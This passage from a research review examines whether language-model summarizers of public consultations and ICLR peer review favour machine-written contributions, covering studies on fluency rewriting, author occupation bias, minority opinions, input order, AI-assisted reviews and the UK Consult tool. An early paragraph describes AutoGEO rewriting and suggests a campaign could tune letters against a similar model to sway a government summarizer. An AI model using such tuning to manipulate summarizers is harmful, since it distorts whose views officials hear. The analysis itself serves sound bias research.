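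Fluency still deserves attention because most people want it from a chatbot. The rise from 18.72% to 20.21% is a relative gain of 8%, but it may not hold up elsewhere. In *SAGEO Arena* (2026), fluency rewriting lowered the page's hit rate (roughly, how often it got through) in six of nine combinations of target and search stage and raised it in the other three, with changes ranging from −19% to +30%.

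The same instructions lowered the visibility of pages that a model had written. *Think Before Writing* attributes this to saturation, meaning that already fluent text has no gaps left to fix and further rewriting makes it repetitive. So a respondent might gain a little visibility by polishing a rough draft, but might lose some by asking a second chatbot to improve a letter the first one wrote.

The largest gain, 4.13 points, came from AutoGEO, a method that learns which features a search engine favours and rewrites pages to match. A campaign could target a government's summarizer in the same way by testing versions of its letter on a similar model. That would be a more serious problem than any accidental effect of chatbot prose, though a consultation summary, unlike a search answer, seldom depends on picking a few sources from a large index.

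### Public comments summarized one at a time

Kim and colleagues used 182 real public comments on two US proposals, one on the Interior Department's rules for environmental reviews and one on repealing greenhouse gas standards. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarized each comment separately, with the instruction "Summarize this public comment". The models received each comment once without an author and 32 times with one, using sixteen names, each paired with "financial analyst" and with "street vendor". They also received about half of the comments with added mistakes. In all, the models wrote more than 106,000 summaries.

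The main measure was the cosine similarity between the whole summary and the whole comment. This is a cruder test than coverage because it doesn't compare individual sentences. The study also recorded each summary's tone, reading level and length relative to the comment.

Two language models that took no part in the summarizing rated how well each comment was written, from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and people settled the larger disagreements. Each extra point of average quality went with a similarity 0.094 higher. The test statistics in the study's appendix imply that the separate dimensions account for these shares of the variation in similarity from comment to comment. (The dimensions overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

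| Dimension of writing quality | Share of variation in similarity |
|---|---|
| Organization: logical order, transitions | 63% |
| Content: clear position, developed support | 61% |
| Vocabulary: range and precision | 52% |
| Language use: grammar, sentence variety | 46% |
| Mechanics: spelling, punctuation, capitals | 17% |

A chatbot readily supplies organization and vocabulary, so these figures suggest that machine-written comments would get more faithful summaries. But the figures are correlations, and people who organize a comment well usually have more to say in it. The similarity score may also be higher for orderly, formal comments because they sound like the summaries. Scores for thin comments are less reliable, since about 9% of the summaries were longer than the original comment, and anything the model added would lower the similarity.

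Kim and colleagues also tested mechanics by experiment, and their results show how misleading a correlation like the one in the mechanics row can be. They took 94 comments from the lower half for quality and added only misspellings, wrong capitals, missing articles and similar errors. Similarity changed by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. Tone and reading level didn't change detectably either, and the effect on length was tiny. Such errors are therefore correlated with less faithful summaries but don't cause them, presumably because hurried writers also develop their arguments less. The same could be true of organization, which nobody varied by experiment.

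The added errors came to 2 to 2.5 per 100 words, about half the rate documented among native English speakers. A comment with an error in every line might fare worse. But for ordinary typing mistakes, the result is clear enough, and it removes one of the more obvious reasons to expect summarizers to favour a chatbot's cleaner text.

### The street vendor and the financial analyst

The same comment had a similarity score 0.010 lower when it was attributed to a street vendor than when it was attributed to a financial analyst. That is about a ninth of the difference associated with one point of writing quality. Summaries of the vendor's comments also had a reading level 0.7 school grades lower and a slightly more positive tone. The similarity gap appeared in all eight models, ranging from roughly 0.9% for Google's to 1.3% for Anthropic's, and in both rulemakings and under two other prompts.

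Kim and colleagues suggest that models may associate professional status with credibility, or may have seen more financial analysts than street vendors discussing regulation. Part of the effect could also come from the measures, which compare each summary with the original comment. The summaries they print mention the author's occupation, as in "Mary Miller, a street vendor", but the original comment has no such phrase. Adding any name and occupation lowered similarity by nearly 0.04 on average across the eight models, several times the difference between the two occupations. "Street vendor" may well move a summary's embedding further from a text on environmental law than "financial analyst" does.

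Reading level has a similar problem. The study used the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which adds 11.8 grades for each extra syllable per word. "Financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor". In a 100-word summary that mentions the occupation once, the swap alone accounts for

11.8 × 3/100 ≈ 0.35 grades

or half of the measured difference. Removing the introductory phrase from each summary before scoring it would show how much of either effect is real.

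The most striking example is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a detailed summary of one text when no author was given, but when the text was attributed to Mary Miller, street vendor, the summary included the line "No further substantive feedback was provided." The text was a notice from the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, in which the Environmental Protection Agency asks for comments on draft risk evaluations. It contained no argument from a citizen, so the second summary is a fairly reasonable description of what Miller had contributed.

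*When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a conference abstract with preliminary results, makes a much stronger claim, that models infer people's education from their writing style and favour professional prose. This would give machine-written comments an advantage. The test it describes keeps each comment's text the same and varies the author's stated age, gender, education, politics and location. Because the text never changes, the test can detect whether models react to those labels, but not whether they react to writing style. The abstract also reports gendered language in summaries of women's comments, whereas Kim and colleagues found no effect of gender on any of their measures.

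Kim and colleagues' results may not carry over to a mixed record, because they summarized each comment separately. A summary of one comment has room for all its main points. When a six-sentence summary covers 400 comments, a feature that made no difference in their study might determine which of two similar comments supplies the wording, and one that had a large effect might stop mattering because so little of each comment remains. Spelling is also only a small part of machine style, and the error experiment didn't change phrasing, tone, length or the order of the points.

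### Minority opinions in large prompts

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the contributions do compete. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, has 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions ranging from tipping to tariffs. Five models wrote 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one question, then rated a summary on how well it represented that view, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models. Average scores ranged from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of model made a fairly modest difference.

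For each of two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the US. Those who said yes got lower representation scores from every model. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers attributed the larger gap to how few people held minority views on tariffs.

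Self-description does not reliably identify who is in a minority, so the researchers also identified unusual opinions automatically, by finding those whose embeddings lay far from the rest. Across all ten questions, unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower on average. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across individual models, far above the difference between random groups.

A short summary can't report every unusual view, so some gap of this kind is unavoidable. The study has no human-written summaries to show how small the gap could be. The scores also come from a model trained on quite noisy ratings. Such a model tends to predict scores close to the average, so people with minority views might report a larger gap than the scores show.

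Suppose that 20% of the human-written contributions in a record are unusual and only 5% of the machine-written ones are. With a penalty of 0.036 for unusual opinions, the machine-written group would score higher by

(0.20 − 0.05) × 0.036 ≈ 0.005

on average. With the largest gap from the tariff question it would be 0.012. Either figure would be hard to notice in a single summary, but the loss falls entirely on people with unusual views, and an average over the whole record hides it.

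### The order of the input

A summarizer that reads contributions in sequence may give more weight to the first ones. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested this with 120 American news articles on abortion. The articles formed 40 sets, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral, all of similar length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set six times, once for each possible order of the articles.

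The overview resembled an article more closely when that article came first, as measured by BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context. Scores were 0.021 to 0.038 higher for an article in first place than for the same kind of article in second or third, and second and third place did not differ. After correction for multiple tests, position had no significant effect on ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, or on SummaC, which estimates whether the article supports what the overview says.

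Ma argues that SummaC is not sensitive enough to detect a subtle bias, because an abstract overview rarely reuses an article's statements. That may be so, but the results would also fit a model that takes its framing and vocabulary from the first article while reporting the claims of all three about equally. In a consultation, this would affect how the summary is worded more than what it includes.

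*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested larger prompts and, unlike the previous study, found no consistent effect of input order, although its abstract and introduction include warnings that models are sensitive to it. In the test, reported in the appendix, GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model summarized the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on two questions, and representation scores varied along the list without a trend. One explanation is that being first matters when the first item makes up a third of the input and hardly at all when it makes up a thousandth. The two studies also used different models and measures, so prompt size may not explain the different results.

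Order within a text may also matter. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) traced pairs of adjacent words in model-written summaries back to the source. They came from the first 20% of the source much more often than from the rest, and the imbalance was greater than in the reference summaries in the standard datasets. The models are now old. Some imbalance is also right for news, because journalists put the main facts first. In a consultation, though, a summary may be more likely to include an objection that a chatbot states in its first line than one that a person raises after two paragraphs about their own situation.

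### Predictions for machine-written contributions

**Length.** Officials report that chatbots make submissions longer, but no experiment has varied a contribution's length while keeping its points the same, so there is no direct evidence that length helps. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the data from Kim and colleagues, better-written comments got summaries that were shorter relative to the comments' length, which suggests that summary length isn't simply proportional to word count. But Mahajan's audit of the Canadian consultation found that the summaries covered short answers less well.

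The choice of measure could produce a length effect by itself. A single embedding of a long submission averages over all its topics and may not closely match any summary sentence. A method that searches for any passage supporting a claim is more likely to find a match in a long submission, because it has more passages. An auditor could therefore find that the same summary underrepresents or overrepresents long submissions, depending on the measure.

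The evidence tentatively supports an advantage for explicitly structured text. Organization was the best predictor of similarity in the public comments, and rewriting human-written web pages for fluency helped them a little. Neither result isolates the effect of structure. To do that, an experimenter would have to change only the order and labelling of a comment's arguments, keeping the arguments themselves and, as far as possible, their wording.

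**Conventional claims.** Summarizers cover common opinions better than unusual ones, and different models seem to prioritize similar information. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize the same documents at different lengths and tracked which questions about a document each summary could answer. If even the shortest summary answered a question, the model had evidently prioritized that information. These priorities were generally consistent across model families and sizes but matched people's judgements only weakly. The models also couldn't report their priorities accurately when asked, so an official would learn little by asking a summarizer what it prioritizes.

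If chatbots tend to include the same points in a letter that summarizers tend to keep, those points have an advantage regardless of the letter's prose style. Switching to another company's model wouldn't remove that advantage. This is an inference, because the study tested how models summarize documents, not which points they include when writing.

Whether a claim is conventional also depends on the rest of the record. Spangher and colleagues found that most of the content in model-written comments matched nothing in the comments people had sent. In a record with only a few machine-written contributions, their standard points might therefore be unusual, and the summarizer would leave them out. If a third of the record came from chatbots, the same points would be common. The evidence thus supports an advantage for common claims, which would extend to machine-written contributions only when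 there are enough of them.

**Repetition across contributions.** Machine-written texts resemble one another. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) found that machine-written reviews had a less varied vocabulary than human-written ones and differed less from each other. They also covered a narrower range of emotions, with admiration by far the most common. Consultation responses may differ from reviews, but they would tend to be similarly uniform if people used the same chatbot to answer the same question.

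Repetition has opposite effects on inclusion and prominence. Suppose 40 chatbot letters all make the same point, while 60 people each make a different one. A six-sentence summary gives one sentence to the chatbots' point and five to the people's points, with two people covered in each. The summary then represents all 40 chatbot letters but only 10 of the 60 people. However, the chatbots' point gets only a sixth of the summary, although it accounts for 40% of the contributions.

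| | Contributions covered | Share of the record | Share of the summary's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 40 of 40 | 40% | 1 of 6, or 17% |
| Human-written | 10 of 60 | 60% | 5 of 6, or 83% |

Summaries include the machine-written letters at six times the rate of the human ones but give them less than half their share of prominence. Results from DeliberationBank are consistent with the inclusion result, since summaries scored higher on questions where opinions were more concentrated. A study that reported only one of the two measures could suggest that summaries either overweight or underweight machine-written letters, depending on the measure.

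Repetition could also make a point more prominent, if a summarizer treated it as a sign of importance and put the point in the opening sentence. Neither DeliberationBank nor the study of reviews measured how much space repeated points receive.

Authorship doesn't determine where a contribution comes in the prompt, so an order effect favours neither kind of text unless the contributions are sorted in a way that separates machine-written from human-written ones. Sorting by timestamp, which responses usually have, could do this, because an organized campaign with a writing tool can submit its letters in the first days, while people who write their own take longer. Sorting by length or alphabetically by organization could also separate them. However, the large-prompt test found no benefit from coming early, so the evidence that a contribution's position gives it an advantage is weak and partly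 contradictory. It is more plausible that a contribution benefits from stating its main point early, though the evidence for this comes mainly from older models and other kinds of text.

### Style, clarity and added arguments

Suppose a street vendor objects to a proposed limit on generator emissions in a rambling comment, and mentions in the fourth sentence that a compliant generator costs two months' income. Having a chatbot correct the spelling would probably make no difference to the summary, but having it move the cost to the top and separate it from a complaint about parking might well help. Few people would call that unfair, because the chatbot would only have made the vendor's own argument easier to find.

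The chatbot could also add two arguments about enforcement and exemptions for small businesses. The summarizer would then have three points to draw on instead of one. Whether the chatbot's version deserves the extra space depends on whether a summary should give equal weight to each person or to each argument. The advantage would come from style alone only if the summarizer still gave the chatbot's version more space when both versions had the same points, equally easy to find.

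The experiments on summaries and generated answers provide little evidence for an advantage of that last kind. Correct spelling had a negligible effect, and purely stylistic rewrites of web pages made almost no difference on average. The choice experiments found large preferences for machine text, but both results can be right, because a forced choice counts even a slight preference as a win. The average from the rewriting studies also covers several styles, and fluent prose did better than unusual vocabulary.

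Help from a chatbot might correct an existing bias. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that the gap between the street vendor and the financial analyst was widest for badly written comments and narrowed as the writing improved. If that result holds, a real street vendor would have more to gain from a chatbot than a financial analyst. An audit that recorded only who had used a chatbot would then count the vendor's gain as overweighting.

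## Peer review data

Peer review at machine learning conferences produces mixed records that researchers can examine. A paper submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) usually gets three or four reviews, each with a written assessment and a score. Some reviewers, but not all, write with a language model's help. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then summarizes the reviews in a metareview that recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR publishes the reviews, final scores and metareviews, even for rejected papers.

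A metareview is an area chair's short summary of a small mixed record. All the reviews concern the same paper, so a comparison of human and AI-assisted reviews can hold the subject constant, which is rarely possible in a consultation. The main drawback is that the area chair also has to reach a verdict and may add arguments that no reviewer made. Most published research measures scores and decisions, and very little examines the content of metareviews.

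### Scores for AI-assisted papers

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They applied the word-frequency method to each text and called it AI-assisted if the estimated share of model text was above 15%. By that standard, 26.65% of the reviews but only 3.31% of the papers at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. The share of AI-assisted reviews had nearly doubled from the year before.

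These labels are rough, because the method works better on whole collections than on single reviews, and its reference frequencies came from computer science abstracts, which don't read much like reviews. Random mislabelling would narrow any gap between the two groups.

Average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10, seemed to show favouritism.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
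|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but the bonus was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. That is what one would expect if the preference for machine text that Laurito and colleagues found in product descriptions extended to science. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a regression that allows for differences between research areas:

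Yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Xᵢ + β₂Tᵢⱼ + β₃(Xᵢ × Tᵢⱼ) + area terms + error

Y is the score that review j gives to paper i, X is 1 if the paper is AI-assisted, and T is 1 if the review is AI-assisted. An AI-assisted review adds β₂ to the score of a human paper and β₂ + β₃ to the score of an AI-assisted one, so β₃ is the extra amount that AI-assisted papers receive. The estimate of β₃ is 0.376, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.221 to 0.532.

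The regression still compares different papers, and two papers in the same area can differ greatly in quality. To account for this, Sharma and colleagues took the 10,945 papers with at least one human and one AI-assisted review, and subtracted each paper's average human review score from its average AI-assisted review score. The difference averaged 0.340 for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for human-written ones. The extra leniency of AI-assisted reviews toward AI-assisted papers was therefore 0.096 points, smaller than in the regression, and the evidence that it was above zero was weak (p = 0.058).

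Sharma and colleagues attribute the original result to weak papers. They sorted the papers by quality, using one randomly chosen human review that they then left out of the comparison. AI-assisted reviews gave papers in the lowest group 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but scored the other groups about the same. AI-assisted papers were also much more likely to be in the lowest group: 173 of 333 were (52%), compared with 2,595 of 9,436 human papers (27.5%). Suppose that an AI-assisted review adds 0.45 points to any weak paper and nothing to any other. The average bonus is then

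0.52 × 0.45 ≈ 0.23 for AI-assisted papers
0.275 × 0.45 ≈ 0.12 for human papers

The gap of 0.11 arises without favouritism and is about the size of the gap in the within-paper comparison, but it is less than a third of 0.376. The rest of the 0.376 probably reflects other differences between papers. For example, the AI-assisted papers that got an AI-assisted review may have been better than those that didn't.

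Some favouritism could remain, though a large general preference looks unlikely. When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately for each quality group, AI-assisted papers of middling quality still got about 0.5 points of extra leniency from AI-assisted reviews. The within-paper comparison showed no significant difference for those papers, but it included only 131 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a small effect.

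### Reviews written entirely by a model

People who use a model to write a review can still overrule it, so Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-4o alone by having it review papers from the three conferences, including 540 from ICLR 2025. Nearly all its scores were 6 or 7. Its scores for ICLR papers were higher than the human reviewers' scores by 2.25 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 points for human-written papers, a difference of 0.625.

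This gap could also arise without any preference for machine text. A reviewer that gives every paper 6.5 scores a paper 2.5 points too high if people give it 4, but only 1.5 points too high if they give it 5. In the table above, human reviewers scored AI-assisted papers about one point lower than human papers, so a constant score could produce a gap larger than 0.625. The gap was within 0.04 points of zero among accepted ICLR papers, and also at NeurIPS and ICML, where most of the public papers are accepted.

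Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) got a less reassuring result in *LLM-REVal*, using a simulation they have since updated with newer models. They took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. The models made up the experimental results, but the researchers capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed both sets. All three scored the machine-written papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on average, and accepted 9 to 24 percentage points more of them.

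People disagreed with the models about some of these papers. The researchers picked the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead and asked two annotators to judge each pair without knowing who had written which paper. The annotators chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. If people had no preference, human papers would win at least 17 of the 27 untied judgements about one time in eight. The pairs with the largest leads are also the ones in which the model reviewers were most likely to have made a mistake. The check shows that people don't share the models' strongest preferences, but it doesn't show that they would prefer the human papers across all 100 pairs.

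The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues studied real papers containing some model text and used human scores to measure quality. Li, Gu and colleagues studied papers written entirely by a model and had human judgements for only 15 pairs. In a test closer to what most people do with a chatbot, a model polished human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text.

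The model reviewers also scored papers that mainly exposed risks or failures 0.31 to 0.48 points below papers proposing new methods, although human reviewers had given both groups the same scores. A summarizer with a similar tendency might play down contributions that report problems, whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Confident wording

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) separated confident tone from native-sounding English, two features that polishing often changes together. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR papers in four ways: to sound confident, to sound cautious, and to resemble the English of native or of non-native writers. The instructions prohibited changing the scientific content or introducing grammatical mistakes. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

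Confident wording clearly affected scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. The figures were 20% and 8% for GPT-5.5, and 36% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Native-sounding English had no significant effect on any of the six models' scores. Similarly, spelling mistakes hardly changed summaries of public comments.

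A model wrote both the cautious and the confident version in each comparison, so the preference is for a style, not for machine authorship. It is mostly a penalty for caution, since all six models scored the cautious version below the original paper but only two scored the confident version above it. The cautious versions also differed from the originals in hedging much more than the confident versions did, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words against 1.5 in the originals.

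A consultation response that says "I may be wrong, but it seems to me" could therefore be at a disadvantage against one that makes its point without hedging. Chatbot-written responses would benefit only if they hedge less than people's do, which the study didn't test. The study also measured scores, not summaries, and a summarizer might report a cautious objection as fully as a confident one.

### Influence on decisions

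A 2024 study by Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), the AI-assisted review had the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) puts the average difference at about 0.14 points and reports a 3.1% increase in the probability of acceptance. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) describes that increase as a correlation for borderline papers. Higher scores would raise acceptance rates even if area chairs gave every review equal weight, so these figures don't show that AI-assisted reviews counted for more.

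Sharma and colleagues also measured influence by checking how often each kind of review agreed with the final decision. A review agreed if it scored an accepted paper above 5 or a rejected paper at 5 or below. Human reviews agreed 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted ones 73.8%. The gap was wider for papers that the left-out human reviewer had scored at 5 (75.0% against 69.5%), and it disappeared for those scored at 8.

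They take this as a sign that human reviews have more influence, but a lenient review can have equal influence and still agree with the decision less often. Suppose two human reviewers score a paper at 5 and an AI-assisted review scores it at 6. An area chair who weighs all three equally sees an average of 5.33 and rejects the paper. The AI-assisted review then counts as disagreeing, although it had as much weight as the others. ICLR rejected about 69% of the papers in the data, so lenient reviewers often disagree with the decision. Among papers scored at 5, 91.6% of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed favoured a paper that ICLR rejected.

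Newer data suggest that leniency isn't the whole explanation. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined 8,015 papers from ICLR 2026 that had at least one human review and one that the detector Pangram had labelled as fully AI-generated. The average human score predicted acceptance better than the average AI score, with an AUC of 0.822 compared with 0.710. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Adding a point to every AI score would leave the AUC unchanged, so uniform leniency can't produce this gap. But papers usually have more human reviews than AI-generated ones, and an average of several scores tends to predict better than a single score.

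None of these figures measures how much of a metareview's text comes from each review. The lower agreement counts against the idea that area chairs simply adopt the verdicts of AI-assisted reviews, but it provides no evidence either way about overweighting in the summary. An area chair could take most of the metareview's points from a well-organized AI-assisted review and still reject the paper that review recommended.

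*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned willing reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Random assignment avoids some of the problems with comparing reviewers who chose to use a model with those who didn't. For 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. In a separate comparison of papers, the policy also had almost no effect on final decisions.

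However, many reviewers didn't follow the policies. Pangram classified 48.2% of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35.4% under the permissive policy, so the policy changed that label for only about 13% of reviews. If the whole effect came through those reviews, the interval for the effect of using a model would be roughly

−0.067 / 0.128 ≈ −0.5 to 0.071 / 0.128 ≈ 0.6

That is wide enough to include a quarter-point difference like the one at ICLR. The experiment mainly shows that changing the policy had little effect.

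Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were also about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher for quality. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators rated reviews higher when researchers had padded them without adding useful information. If human readers reward padding, an area chair may give a long AI-assisted review extra weight even when no model summarizes the reviews.

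Area chairs may react differently when they know that a review came from a model. At the 2026 AAAI conference, all 22,977 papers that went to full review got one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human ones. In a survey of those involved, which Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people don't always notice what has influenced them.

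### Metareviews as summaries of mixed records

Area chairs now often use models to write metareviews. Using the same word-frequency test, Sharma and colleagues classified up to 49% of the ICLR 2025 metareviews as AI-assisted. In a survey after ICML 2026, 75 of 160 area chairs told Kim, Deng and colleagues that they had used a model in their work as area chairs. Of the 72 who described how, 45.8% had used it to bring together the reviewers' perspectives and 5.6% to draft parts of a metareview. Models therefore already summarize many mixed records in peer review, at least informally.

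Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted metareviews led to different decisions when the scores were the same. They modelled the probability P that a paper is accepted as

log[P / (1 − P)] = b₁ × mean score + b₂ × spread of scores + b₃M + area terms

where M is 1 if the metareview is AI-assisted. They estimated b₃ at 0.214, which raises the odds of acceptance by about 24%. A paper with an even chance under a human metareview would have a 55% chance under an AI-assisted one. The coefficient for the mean score, b₁, was 3.327, so an AI-assisted metareview is worth as much as an extra 0.06 points on the paper's average score. (The confidence interval that Sharma and colleagues give for b₃, 0.204 to 0.224, is too narrow for about 19,000 papers. An ordinary interval would extend at least 0.05 on either side.)

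This association doesn't show that the model swayed the area chair. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use a model mainly for acceptances, which need little more than a summary, and write rejections themselves because those need detailed criticism. More lenient area chairs may also be more likely to use models. The regression doesn't account for whether the reviews were AI-assisted, so it can't show whether AI-assisted metareviews gave such reviews more weight.

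Metareviews written entirely by a model were much harsher. GPT-4o read all the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and recommended accepting 44. The conference accepted 107, including all 44, so the only disagreements were over papers that GPT-4o would have rejected. GPT-4o's recommendations matched 76.9% of the decisions with a human metareview and 68.9% of those with an AI-assisted one. The second figure would probably be higher if area chairs who used models had copied the models' recommendations, although they may have used other models or different prompts.

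GPT-4o was thus generous when it reviewed papers but harsh when it summarized reviews. Its reviews would have been a poor guide to its metareviews, so the results of any of the choice experiments may not apply to summaries.

A metareview's text may be most open to bias when reviewers disagree. *AI for Auto-Research*, a 2026 survey of AI tools for science, finds that when reviewers fundamentally disagree about a paper, generated metareviews are often "diluted compromises" rather than clear positions. AI-assisted reviews give fewer harsh scores than human ones. If their text is similarly mild, a compromise between a mild AI-assisted review and a severe human one could sound more like the AI-assisted review, even if the model gave both equal attention.

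Repetition could have a similar effect, because an area chair may read the same point in two reviews as independent agreement. In a simulation with 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. In the real ICLR 2026 reviews, the difference in similarity was much smaller, with 0.486 for AI-generated reviews of different papers and 0.467 for the rest.

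Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review*, come closest to measuring what a metareview takes from each review. They had three models write metareviews for 2,831 ICLR papers from 2019 or earlier, then computed the average similarity between each metareview and the reviews it summarized:

MRSim = (1/n) Σ sim(metareview, reviewᵢ)

Generated metareviews were more similar to the reviews than human metareviews were. This suggests that a model sticks more closely to the record, while an area chair adds more of their own material. Any imbalance in the reviews would then be more likely to carry over into a generated metareview. But all the reviews predated ChatGPT, so the study could not compare human-written reviews with machine-written ones.

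Searches found no study of whether generated metareviews draw more of their points from AI-written reviews than from human ones. Most of the materials for one exist, because Sharma and colleagues have generated metareviews for papers whose reviews they can label. A researcher could measure how similar each generated metareview is to the paper's AI-assisted reviews and to its human reviews, then compare the gap with the same gap for the area chair's own metareview. A gap that appeared only in the generated metareviews could still reflect shared vocabulary or a difference in content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a 2026 study of 18,000 ICLR reviews, found that AI-generated reviews cited different strengths and weaknesses from human ones and were 32% less likely to praise a paper's clarity.

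The accept-or-reject decision could also distort the comparison. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that early metareview systems predicted the decision first and then wrote the text to fit it. A metareview written to justify a rejection will draw mostly on the critical reviews, which at ICLR are more often the human ones. AI-assisted reviews could then seem underweighted in rejections and overweighted in acceptances, even if the summarizer took no account of how the reviews were written.

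## Pilots and audits of summary tools in use

Area chairs use language models informally, but the British government has built tools for analysing consultations and published evaluations of them. The evaluators checked whether accuracy differed between groups of respondents, such as disabled and non-disabled people. Neither these evaluations nor an independent audit of two official summaries in Canada compared human-written with machine-written responses. The evaluations do document the tools' mistakes, some of which could affect the two kinds of response differently.

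### How officials use Consult

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers within DSIT, made Consult, the chain of prompts that drafts a list of themes and assigns responses to them. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, which was about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation received about 2,000 responses and had six open questions to analyse.

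*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how policy staff revised the themes Consult produced. Consult first processed all the answers to each question and produced a long list of themes, a condensed list, and a few example answers for each theme. Policy staff then suggested themes to merge, split, add or reword. For instance, they divided a theme on "all protected characteristics" into one theme per characteristic. An engineer made the changes, used Consult to keep the wording neutral and find new examples, and sent the list back. Staff found the several rounds of this exhausting, and afterwards some thought they should have trusted the original list more.

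Consult then assigned each answer to themes on the approved list. Six reviewers divided the answers among themselves. They saw each answer with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks they disagreed with, spending a median of 23 seconds per answer. Officials got a count of the answers that raised each theme.

According to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, published in May 2025, officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without checking every answer, though they would still review the themes and could search the sorted responses on a dashboard. By July 2026, demand for Consult exceeded capacity. DSIT had opened a waitlist and was planning a full rollout across government in 2027.

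### What the F1 score measures

The evaluations report accuracy as an F1 score, which compares the themes Consult gave an answer with the themes a reviewer gave it. It combines precision, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reviewer chose themes A, B and C and Consult chose only A and B, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators calculate this for each answer and take the average, so an answer with ten themes counts no more than an answer with one.

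Consult's average score in Scotland was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of answers. Consult later scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers on responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The two groups scored 0.74 against each other, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the largest test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer, and pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

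Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about the ranking of themes than exact counts, and the rankings changed little. On the Scottish question with the fewest themes, no theme moved more than one place. But the counts differed a lot. Consult found its top theme in 318 answers, while the reviewers found it in 250. Consult found its second theme in 277 answers and the reviewers found it in 329, so the two themes swapped places. An error of that size might matter to an official who wants to know which of two arguments the public made more often.

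### Reviewers who start from the tool's answer

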